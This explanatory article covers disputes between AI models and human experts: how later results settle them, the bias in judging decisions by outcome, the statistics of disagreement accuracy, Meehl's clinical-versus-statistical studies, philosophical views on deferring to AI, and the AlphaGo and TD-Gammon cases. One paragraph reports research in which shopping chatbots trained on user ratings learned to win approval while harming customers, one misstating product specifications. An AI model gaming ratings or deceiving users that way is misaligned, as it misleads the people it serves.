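# AI judgments that contradicted human experts before results settled the question

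## How a dispute between a model and experts arises and gets settled

Computer programs now assess questions once left to human experts, such as who stands better in a chess game, where a storm will go, what shape a protein takes, and whether a scan shows cancer. When a program and the experts disagree, someone often has to choose between them before anybody can know who is right. Later events sometimes support the experts and sometimes the program. Many people concluded that they supported the Go program AlphaGo after it played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People draw at least three different conclusions about when to follow a model that experts contradict, and much of their disagreement is about what a later result can prove.

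Take an invented case. A water company runs a program that estimates from sensor data which of its pumps are about to break down.

1. The program puts the chance that pump 14 will fail within thirty days at 80%.
2. Two maintenance engineers inspect the pump, find nothing wrong and write in the log that the alarm comes from a faulty sensor.
3. The manager cannot tell who is right. She goes with the program, because its earlier warnings have mostly come true, and hires a standby pump.
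4. On day nineteen pump 14 seizes.
5. An analyst compares the forecast and the log entry with the event, and scores the program right and the engineers wrong.

The 80% forecast was a *contested judgment*, meaning a model's assessment that experts rejected or doubted on record before anyone knew the result. The log entry matters because, without a dated objection, the engineers could sincerely remember having had their own doubts about the pump. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to people who did not know it.

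The seizure is the *settling result* in this case. A settling result is the later event, measurement, stronger computation or proof that people use to decide who was right. A contested judgment is *vindicated* if the settling result supports it and *refuted* if the result goes against it. Approval at the time is not a settling result, even when it comes from the people the advice affects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping-advice chatbots on ratings given at the end of each conversation. During training, the ratings rose while the real value of the purchases to the customers fell until it was negative; one chatbot claimed that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their ratings, ratings and value rose together. A language model played the customers and raters in the training runs, but a smaller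 study with human participants gave similar results.

In step 3 the manager showed *deference*, which means acting on a model's judgment because of its source, without being able to confirm it oneself. If she had ordered a vibration test and acted on the reading, she would have had a check of her own. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind". Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson can often gather evidence about the expert without understanding the expert's subject, so deference need not be blind. The manager's choice also happened to preserve the evidence. If she had replaced pump 14 on day two, nobody would have seen what happened on day nineteen, and a new pump running smoothly would not have been evidence about the old one.

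The forecast was a probability, so one test of the program is its *calibration*, or how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the program is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 pumps that it gives an 80% chance of failing will fail. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of a language model by sorting its forecasts into ten bands of stated probability and comparing each band with the share of events that happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average gap fell from about 22 percentage points to 10 after they trained the model on the outcomes of past events. They all work at the company that developed the training method. A program can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone choose which pump to repair, for example if it gives every pump a 20% chance of failing and one in five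 fails.

### What different results can settle

A single good outcome is the weakest kind of result for settling a dispute. In one of Baron and Hershey's test cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Suppose, to add a dispute to their case, that the surgeon accepts the 8% figure but colleagues put this man's risk at 30%. The surgeon operates and the man lives. His survival had a 92% chance if the surgeon was right about the risk and a 70% chance if the colleagues were, so it favors the surgeon's figure by about 1.3 to 1. An observer who began undecided between the two figures should now give the surgeon's a 57% chance of being right. Ten such patients would have to survive in a row to raise that to 94%.

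People change their judgment of a decision after learning its outcome by much more than the arithmetic justifies. Baron and Hershey gave twenty students the bypass case with all the facts the physician had, and asked them to rate his decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The sample was tiny, but the effect has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) put the case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap appeared even among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count.

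A single result can be stronger evidence when the two sides' predictions are far apart. If the engineers had put the chance of failure at 10%, the seizure of pump 14 would favor the program's 80% by 8 to 1. Goldman adds that some questions have so many possible answers that a right one is unlikely to be luck, such as which series of steps will land a spaceship on the moon. But the 8 to 1 ratio applies only to pump 14, and the manager has several hundred pumps.

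Repeated outcomes are better evidence than a single outcome. According to Baron and Hershey, outcomes can properly correct beliefs about probabilities only over a series of similar decisions, just as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck reveal its share of red cards. Goldman explains how even a novice can use such a series. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. Someone who repeatedly answers such questions correctly in advance has shown their expertise to novices. The series must include the misses, and it applies to a new case only if that case resembles the earlier ones.

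These disputes also matter for *scalable oversight*, the methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Most of these methods split a hard task into parts and, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out, assume that a person can judge each part correctly, although experts are likely to disagree on some parts. When a result arrives later, people can use it to grade judgments they could not grade at the time.

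A direct check of the disputed case is stronger evidence than repeated outcomes. The company could send pump 14 to a workshop that strips it and measures the wear on the bearing. In chess, analysts can give the disputed position to a better engine (a program that chooses moves and scores positions) and let it calculate for longer. Such a check removes most of the luck from the verdict, but its authority usually depends on its own track record, and it can share the model's mistakes. Two engines that learned the game in the same way may misjudge the same position.

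Exhaustive computation and proof leave the least room for argument. In a chess ending with only a few pieces, a computer can work through every possible line of play and establish whether the position is won, drawn or lost. Even then, people may have been arguing about a different question from the one the computation answers. For example, a move that gives up a theoretical win may have been a sensible try against a tired opponent.

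### How often the model is right when the two sides disagree

Suppose the supplier tells the manager that the program judges 90% of pumps correctly. That figure mostly covers pumps on which the engineers agree with the program, so she has no dispute to settle there. She needs the *disagreement accuracy*, the share of cases in which the model is right among those where it and the experts disagree.

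For yes/no questions it follows from three numbers. Let E be the share of cases that the experts get wrong, M the share that the model gets wrong, and B the joint error rate, the share that both get wrong. The experts' errors consist of the cases in which they alone are wrong and the cases in which both are, so the experts alone are wrong in E − B of all cases. By the same reasoning the model alone is wrong in M − B. With only two possible answers, the sides disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, which happens in (E − B) + (M − B) of cases. The model is right in the first group. Hence:

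disagreement accuracy = (E − B) / (E + M − 2B)

If the engineers are wrong about 20% of pumps and the program is wrong about 10%, then over 1,000 pumps the engineers make 200 errors and the program makes 100. How often each side is right when they disagree depends on how many of those errors overlap.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only the program right | Only the engineers right | Disagreement accuracy |
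|---|---|---|---|---|
| The errors never coincide | 0 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| The errors are independent | 20 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Every program error is also an engineers' error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

So a program that is right 90% of the time may be right in only two thirds of its disputes with people who are right 80% of the time. In the first row, the engineers catch every mistake the program makes, but they also raise two false objections for each good one. In the last row, all their objections are wrong, and the engineers and the program agree on the wrong answer for a tenth of the pumps.

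In practice, the errors of experts and models tend to overlap, though seldom completely. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. The paper proposes audits of the errors that clinicians and language models share, and it found no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires developers to publish the overlap on the same cases. Without that overlap (B), a reader who knows both error rates can work out only a range for the disagreement accuracy, here 67% to 100%.

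In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to groups of three paid online raters and to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The raters' majority was wrong on 37.5% of the questions and the model on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Only the model was right on 15.5% and only the raters on 12.7%, so the model was right in 55% of the cases where only one side was right. The raters were not specialists, and the researchers had picked tasks on which both sides make mistakes.

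The second comparison involved real experts. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained language models and the majority of 48 experts judged 89 pitches in management research. The models alone were right on 32 and the experts alone on 13, which comes to 71%. If each side had been equally likely to win each of those 45 cases, a split that lopsided would turn up less than once in a hundred times. Oddly, this is a better disagreement accuracy than the pump program has in the first two rows of the table, from models that were wrong on 37% of the pitches. The experts were wrong on 58%, and it is the comparison that counts. (Where a question has more than two possible answers, the two sides can also disagree while both are wrong, and the formula leaves those cases out.)

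When a model and experts give yes/no answers on the same set of cases, whichever makes fewer errors is right in most of their disagreements. If the experts make more errors than the model, E is larger than M, so E − B is larger than M − B however many errors they share. This gives a manager who knows nothing else about pump 14 a good argument for going with the program.

Experts usually know something the model doesn't, and the side that is right more often overall can be wrong more often within a subgroup. In one of the tasks Shi and colleagues used, the model and human raters picked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Across all the disagreements on that task, the model was right 100 times and the raters 70. Where the two replies were nearly identical, however, the raters were right 42 times and the model 25. The reversal was larger when the question was whether a household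 robot should carry out a clearly specified task. On the unsafe tasks, the raters alone were right 48 times and the model alone twice. The researchers looked for these patterns after they had the data, which raises the risk of finding flukes. Both patterns recurred, less strongly, with a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The guarantee also fails when the two error rates come from different cases. The supplier may have measured the program's 10% on routine pumps, while the engineers' 20% comes from the difficult ones that colleagues refer to them. On the same pumps, the engineers might have the lower error rate.

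Recorded disputes are also a selected sample of disagreements. In the row with independent errors, the program and the engineers disagree about 260 pumps, and the program is right about 69% of them. If the engineers logged only 100 objections, each because they had seen something specific, and were right in 70 of those cases, the program would be right in only 30% of the recorded disputes.

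## Three views on deferring to a model that experts think is wrong

The manager deciding about pump 14 could get three conflicting pieces of advice. The *record view* is that she should follow whichever side has the better record, even over her engineers' objections. The *sceptical view* is that a program's past successes against experts do not justify following it on questions that no result will ever settle. The *conditional view* is that she should follow the program only as far as independent checks support it. The philosophers and psychologists in the debate do not use these names, and several accept parts of more than one view.

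### Following the better record

The evidence behind the record view is older than modern AI. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. The clinical method relies on informal judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, while the mechanical or statistical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. The psychologist Paul Meehl had already collected early comparisons of the two in a 1954 book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate.

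In one of these studies, Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted each student's first-term grades by putting their high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, predicted the grades no more accurately, even though they had the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form, an interviewer's notes and a talk with the student.

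Burgess studied 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors favored each prisoner. When his count predicted success on parole, it was right 76% of the time, slightly less often than two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists, who could also set difficult cases aside as doubtful. But Burgess worked backward from known outcomes, so his count might have done worse on new prisoners.

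Another of Meehl's cases suggests that experts lose to such crude methods because they are bad at combining their judgments, even when they judge the individual features of a case well enough. Skilled readers of interview records rated particular features of each client. A rough formula combined these ratings, and its predictions correlated 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers forecast each client's progress directly, their forecasts had no validity and did not agree with one another.

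Meehl doubted that formulas would do much worse against the best clinicians than against average ones. Melton tested fourteen counselors on 543 college freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and three were more accurate, but not by a significant margin. At Harvard in 1936, one of three members of the dean's office predicted better than a formula on 100 freshmen, but by too little to rule out luck. Meehl wrote that researchers would have to follow clinicians over time to find out whether some are reliably better.

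Later reviews mostly agree with his count. In a later preface to the book, Meehl cited a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, which covered 136 studies from many fields. Clinicians' informal predictions were more accurate than statistical ones in no more than 5% of them. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

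These figures support deference less directly than they seem to. The reviews group ties with wins for the formula, but a tie is no reason to prefer the formula for accuracy. If both sides make the same number of errors on the same yes/no cases, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements. The formula may still be cheaper, which mattered to Meehl, who thought it unethical to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times what a more accurate forecast would cost. Also, most of the clinicians were not disputing the formula's predictions. They made their own separately, and a researcher compared the scores.

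Some philosophers have argued for deference more generally. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes and rejects a position he calls AI preemptionism. Preemptionists hold that once a system has proved to be a reliable authority in some domain, its answer should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Their argument, which comes from earlier work on authority by Raz and Zagzebski, is that any compromise between a better judge and a worse one risks lowering accuracy.

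The pump figures show how a compromise can do that. If the program's errors are independent of the engineers', a manager who always sides with the program is right in 69% of its disputes with them. If she tries to be fair by siding with the program in a random 69% of disputes and with the engineers in the rest, she is right in only 57%. Making exceptions helps only if she can tell which disputes the engineers are likely to be right about. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her exceptions improve on always following the program when the engineers are right in more than half of them.

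Melton's counselors could make such exceptions. Those who predicted badly on their own did as well as the good predictors once they could use the formula's table. But counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone. The difference was of borderline significance, so the result is only suggestive. Still, the counselors' situation was close to the manager's, because they had extra information about the case, knew what the formula predicted, and could depart from it.

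A clerk can read a two-variable equation, whereas nobody can follow all the calculations in a large neural network. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that physicians can still be justified in believing what such a system tells them. Explanations do not solve the problem, in their view, because the program that produces the explanation may be just as hard to inspect as the one it explains. They rely instead on evidence that the system usually gives trustworthy results, and call this position computational reliabilism. The evidence can come from:

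- comparison of the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on quirks of the model;
- the history of the system's successful and failed uses;
- the judgment of experts.

The last item is hard to apply when experts reject a system's result. If expert approval is a reason to trust a system, then expert rejection of one of its results is presumably a reason to trust that result less, but the theory doesn't specify how much less.

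Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the warning and put safety first. So a physician can base a belief on the algorithm's record and still have to decide, with the patient or the parents, what to do about it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but replied that in medicine the line between justifying a belief and justifying an action is not always clear. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, report that their critics' most prominent shared worry was reliabilism, particularly as an alternative to transparency.

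The distinction can make a dispute less urgent. If a standby pump costs a tenth as much as an unprotected breakdown, hiring one saves money on average whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. The manager could therefore hire one even if she thinks her engineers are probably right.

### Why a record may not reach the disputed case

Skeptics first point to *selection bias* in the disputes people hear about. A program that contradicts the experts and turns out to be right makes a good story, while one that turns out to be wrong often doesn't. If a program wins 60 of 200 disputes, and people retell one in three of its wins and one in twenty of its losses, a listener will hear about 20 wins and 7 losses. She will think the program wins about three quarters of its disputes, when it wins 30%. The bias can also favor the experts, because a machine's absurd blunder makes a good story too, and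 nobody can tell which side it favors without the full count.

People then misread the stories that do reach them. *Hindsight bias*, the effect in Fischhoff's experiments, makes the experts' objection look more foolish once the program has been proved right than it did at the time. *Outcome bias*, which Baron and Hershey found with their bypass case, leads people to judge the decision itself partly by how it turned out. A manager who follows the program will seem shrewd if pump 14 seizes and gullible if it keeps running, although she had the same evidence either way.

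Supporters of the record view have a good answer to objections about selection and hindsight, which is to count every case. Burgess's parole cases and Melton's freshmen were whole samples, so nobody had to pick them from memory. Counting every case does not answer another sceptical argument, that a count measures reliability only for the kinds of case in it.

Meehl himself thought a sweeping generalization was premature and wanted research into which situations suit which method. In all but one of his studies, the outcome was success in training or school, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. A model's record at one hospital may not even hold at another. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

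An objection in the log can be a sign that a pump is unlike the earlier ones, since the engineers may have seen something specific. An average over ordinary pumps is least informative about an unusual one.

Some philosophers object to treating a program as an epistemic authority, which is, roughly, a source so much better placed on some subject that others can rely on it to learn the truth. On the accounts that Lange calls belief-based, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. A pump monitor has no beliefs, so these accounts rule it out. Lange argues that the accounts must be wrong, because some AI systems already serve as authorities. The manager can probably ignore this dispute, since she already relies on a thermometer, which has no beliefs either.

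*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) offers a more useful test, which distinguishes the authority people perceive in a system from legitimate authority. Authority is legitimate when people understand well enough what the technology does and cannot do. A calculator passes this test easily. In a contested case, the two sides are often arguing about whether the model can do the particular task, so the test favors neither side until that question is settled.

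Lange adds three objections to preemptionism that he thinks apply more strongly to AI than to human authorities. The system may lack a consideration that the user has, but because it has been successful, the user may be tempted to assume that it has already taken everything into account. It can also shape what its users read and believe without showing any hesitation that might alert them to an error. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output loses her grounds for a diagnosis without gaining new ones.

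The point about hesitation is overstated. A well-calibrated program that gives a pump a 55% chance of failing instead of 95% indicates uncertainty more precisely than most engineers would. The point about missing considerations is harder to answer, because a probability reflects only the information used to calculate it.

One weakness of the sceptical view is that human experts also have no track record on questions that no result ever settles. They may have decades of practice without ever learning which of their judgments were wrong. A sceptic might reply that colleagues can question a human expert. Lange notes that human experts share a framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasoning, while many AI systems offer nothing comparable. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because people can have plausible reasons for bad forecasts.

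A more consistent sceptic would say that neither side has earned deference on such questions. On this view, the manager should look for an action that is acceptable whoever is right, such as the standby pump. If there is no such action, the sceptic has no further advice for her.

### Broken legs and second opinions

The classic exception to the rule of following a formula comes from Meehl, who did much to establish that rule. In his example, an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation, because it contains no information about the leg, anyone can confirm the fracture, and people who have just broken a leg very rarely go to the cinema. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and the data behind it would include too few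 to estimate their effect.

A fact that an expert knows and the model lacks counts as a broken leg only if it is nearly decisive about the outcome and someone has established it. Melton's counselors had extra test scores and talked with each student for 45 minutes or more, but using this information still tended to make the formula's predictions worse. The engineers' claim that the alarm came from a faulty sensor would have been a broken leg if they had tested the sensor and found it faulty. But they were only guessing at why the program disagreed with them, so the claim restated their original opinion.

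Meehl gave another reason to ask for the fact itself. In 1986, he listed fear for their jobs, threats to their self-image and ignorance of the data among the reasons colleagues still rejected his conclusion. An objection can come from such motives and still be correct, but the engineers' motives would not affect a test of the sensor.

Lange turns the idea of justified exceptions into a rule. Users should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

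1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The broken leg falls under the fourth condition. The third matters most for contested judgments, because experts have objected in every one of them, and its effect depends on the word "comparably". A user following the rule would withhold deference every time if the experts make about as many errors as the model, but if they make far more, their disagreement alone changes nothing. Applying the rule therefore requires first measuring how the two sides compare on the same cases.

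Withholding deference also leaves the user without an answer. Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question when they are equally well placed to answer it, and many hold that peers who discover a disagreement should both become less confident. That is reasonable advice about belief, but it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat a patient. Lange cites Kempt and Nagel, who argue for using second opinions from other humans to resolve disagreements between AI and human experts.

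The value of a second opinion depends on whose mistakes it shares. Suppose two doctors and an algorithm are each right in 80% of yes/no cases, and the algorithm's errors are independent of the doctors'. When the first doctor and the algorithm disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The second doctor then judges the case without knowing either conclusion. If her errors are also independent of the first doctor's, whichever side she agrees with has an 80% chance of being right. But the two doctors may have learned from the same textbooks. If she repeats half of her colleague's errors, agreeing with him raises his chance only to 64%, while agreeing with the algorithm raises its chance to 80%, so a second opinion is more informative when it goes against the expert's own profession.

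Supporters of the record view object that every check brings back the human judgment that made the formula worse in Melton's study. To address this, the manager should also track how often the engineers are right when she overrules the program on their word. If they are right in most cases, the exceptions are helping. If not, she should stop making them, or allow them only for faults that somebody has measured. The two views differ less on this point than their supporters suggest, since both would decide by counting.

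Lange's other reason for keeping people involved is that experts who always defer lose the skill to notice when the system fails, and then no check is left. This concern is fair, though experts could also stay in practice on old cases without overruling the system on live ones.

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that independent checks are unavailable for the questions where people most want help. Supporters of the conditional view can accept this, since they give the same advice as sceptics when nobody can check anything about a judgment. Lange expects few current systems to meet his requirements, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. The conditional and sceptical views differ in the many cases where nobody can confirm the answer but people can test some of what it depends on, such as the state of a sensor.

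### What would decide between them

Some of the disagreement is about values, as in the choice between giving antibiotics early and waiting, but most of it depends on facts that vary by field.

One question is how much a result proves. The record view depends on results that are plentiful, complete and about the question in dispute. If a "vindication" usually shows something narrower, such as that a move won the game, the records are weaker evidence than they look, and more results of the same kind will not fix that.

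Another factor is how often the model is right when it disagrees with experts. If it is right in 95% of those cases, hardly any exception to deferring is worth making, but at 55%, even a mediocre way of deciding which side to trust could do better than always siding with the model. Meehl's reviews mainly report overall accuracy, so they don't show how often the models were right in disagreements.

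The pattern of the model's errors also matters. If they are scattered at random among the disputes, nobody can do better than always following the side that is right more often. If they cluster, as Claude's did when Shi and colleagues gave it two nearly identical replies to compare, people can learn when to make an exception. But a cluster is useful only if someone recognizes it in time. An analyst who finds after a year that the program misjudges pumps with new bearings can improve next year's decisions if the pattern holds, but not the decisions already made.

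The hardest disagreement is over whether a model's track record carries over to tasks where no result will come. Supporters of the record view expect a model that has beaten the experts on every question with a known answer to beat them on related questions without one. Sceptics reply that the questions with answers may be different because developers could train and correct the model on them. The questions without answers can't be scored, but researchers can withhold the answers to other questions and measure how well a record on one kind of task predicts success on another.

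## Does a won game show that the disputed move was right?

The result of a board game depends on dozens of decisions by each side, so a win doesn't by itself show that one disputed move was right. Board games still seem the easiest place to settle a dispute between a program and experts, because the winner is clear, players record every move, and anyone can set up the disputed position again. The most famous contested judgment in AI is a single move in Go, and people usually call it right because the program went on to win.

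In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The game can continue in far too many ways for any program to check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, uses two neural networks to search selectively. A *policy network* reduces the breadth of the search by giving each possible move a probability, so that the search concentrates on the likely ones. A *value network* reduces the depth by estimating from a position alone who will win, so that the search need not follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo tries many continuations this way and plays the move that does best.

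### Move 37

On March 10, 2016, AlphaGo played the second of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37, it placed a black stone diagonally next to Lee's last stone, on the fifth line from the right edge. Go players usually fight for the corners and edges first, and a stone that far in seems to let the opponent take solid territory along the side. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written before game 3 by someone who watched live, says the move first looked like a beginner's. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, thought the move was a transmission error. Lee left his chair, took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply, and lost the game on move 211.

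Google DeepMind still describes the move as "pivotal" on its website. In a text on Google Arts & Culture for a 2019 exhibition, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win.

Many accounts also mention a figure of 1 in 10,000. Google, which owns DeepMind, explained after the match that this was the chance of a human playing the move. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, says the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The figure doesn't measure the chance that the move would win or that it was correct. A pointless stone in an empty corner would also get a tiny probability, because strong players wouldn't choose that either.

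Accounts of the game disagree about whether the move mattered. According to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Lee said he had never felt ahead. Hassabis said AlphaGo's estimates had pointed to a win from the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was leading. But the blogger cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. In Google's match diary, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blames the defeat on mistakes Lee made in the endgame, when he was short of time. If Yoo is right, AlphaGo could probably have played a more ordinary move 37 and still won.

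Nobody could resolve this in 2016 because, as the blogger pointed out, the only player strong enough to check the commentators was AlphaGo, whose own move was in dispute.

The win alone is weak evidence that move 37 was right, because another 174 moves followed it. If one commentator thought the move left AlphaGo with a 60% chance of winning and another thought it cut the chance to 50%, the win would favor the first estimate by only 1.2 to 1. The win would be stronger evidence against the view that the move lost the game outright, but none of the doubters gave a number for how much it hurt AlphaGo's chances.

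Stronger engines later gave people a better way to check. The Go analysis site AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo, a free engine. Its *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

KataGo's main developer has since reported that a recent KataGo network, before any search, puts about 25% of its probability on move 37. The engine's evaluation hardly changes over that move and the two or three after it. According to the developer, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. The developer, an expert amateur player, thinks the hard part of move 37 is judging whether the resulting arrangement of stones will be useful 50 or 100 moves later, rather than calculating deeply, since the possible continuations are fairly plain.

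AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a human would play the move. KataGo's 25% is roughly the chance that a strong engine would choose it, because KataGo's network learned from games that the program played against itself. The difference between the two figures therefore does not mean that the move now looks 2,500 times better.

KataGo's analysis therefore supports AlphaGo against the people who thought the move was a blunder, but not Hassabis's claim that the move was critical. If the evaluation stayed level and other moves were about as good, AlphaGo would have won about as often without it. The move may still have unsettled Lee and made him use more time, but a bad move could have done that too.

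KataGo resembles AlphaGo in how it learned and how it searches, so the two could share a mistake, and KataGo has known weaknesses of its own. But this position favors KataGo. Its developer says that engines are much better than people at comparing many reasonable moves, and least reliable in sharp fights where the result depends on a single exact sequence.

### Move 78

Three days later, Lee was behind in game 4 when he played move 78, which placed a white stone between black ones near the center of the board. Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. According to Google's data, it had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo resigned 102 moves later.

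In two tweets reported by NPR (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, thought it was doing well, and realized its error only on move 87. He explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. So for eight moves AlphaGo's evaluation was much too high.

The low probability probably explains part of this. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion among Go players, Uberdude inferred that AlphaGo had hardly examined the move before Lee played it, because its search spends little time on moves it rates as unlikely. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo could search from the new position after Lee played the move, and it still chose a bad reply and misjudged the result.

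Doubts about the move began on the day of the game. A reply to apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, said that two commentators, Myungwan Kim and Haylee, couldn't find a way to make it work if Black answered correctly. It also said that people at the press conference had quoted Gu Li, a leading Chinese player, as calling the move divine. By the next day Redmond had changed his mind. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that, after going carefully through the game, he was convinced that the brilliant move "didn't actually work".

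Redmond's second opinion deserves more weight than his first. He had now worked through the variations, and his conclusion went against a famous result that he had just praised, so outcome bias can't explain it. Professionals can also still sometimes out-calculate engines in sharp fights. KataGo's later analysis supports his conclusion, since according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead for Black. Agreement between a careful human analysis and a strong engine is more convincing than agreement between two similar engines would be.

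In 2018 an amateur tested the move with another free engine, Leela Zero, and got a less clear result. Just before move 78, Leela Zero put Black's winning chances above 80%, and it never tried the move in about five million simulated continuations. When the amateur placed the stone anyway, the engine gave the same weak reply as AlphaGo. He then let it play both sides, and Black still won. This suggests that Black could win even after the weak reply, but it is only one game, and Leela Zero may have been a poor choice to play White's follow-up because it had overlooked the move itself.

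AlphaGo made further mistakes before it lost. Kierulf points out in *Wishful Thinking* that the program maximized its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory. This worked well while it was ahead. After its estimated chance dropped, it began to make threats that Lee could easily answer, including moves 87 and 161. These lost points or wasted later opportunities. So Lee's win depended on several bad moves by AlphaGo. His move 78 would also have failed if AlphaGo had answered it correctly.

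Lee may still have been right to play the move. Several Go players have argued that he had no good moves left and chose the one most likely to provoke an error. If every move loses against perfect play, the best practical choice is the one this opponent will find hardest to answer. The result is relevant evidence that Lee made that choice, because AlphaGo did go wrong. But the people who called the move divine presumably meant that it was good Go, and the win was misleading evidence of that.

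### Thousands of games from one position

Backgammon players cannot judge a play by a single game, because dice rolls determine the outcome of too many games. When they disagree about a play, they can use a *rollout*, in which a computer takes the position after each candidate play, finishes the game several thousand times with different dice rolls, and compares the average results in points. A normal win is worth one point, and a win before the opponent has taken any pieces off the board is worth two.

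Comparing two good plays takes thousands of games because they are often very close in value. If every game were worth one point and the sides were evenly matched, the measured difference between two plays would have a standard error of about 0.14 points after 100 games with each. Chance could easily hide a real advantage of 0.1 points. After 5,000 games with each play, the standard error would be 0.02 points.

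Experts used rollouts to judge the plays of TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro, who wrote the program, describes a disagreement about how to play opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For 30 years nearly all experts had used the 1 for "slotting", moving a single piece to a useful spot where the opponent had a good chance of hitting it. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate the two pieces furthest from home. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published a rollout that favored TD-Gammon's choice. A few top players tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

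Tesauro's other example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup, played before TD-Gammon existed. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double fours and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose half of the same play but moved a different pair of pieces for the rest. In a rollout, its version came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game. Tesauro writes that most experts accepted this, and that some began to revise their ideas about which defensive positions are valuable.

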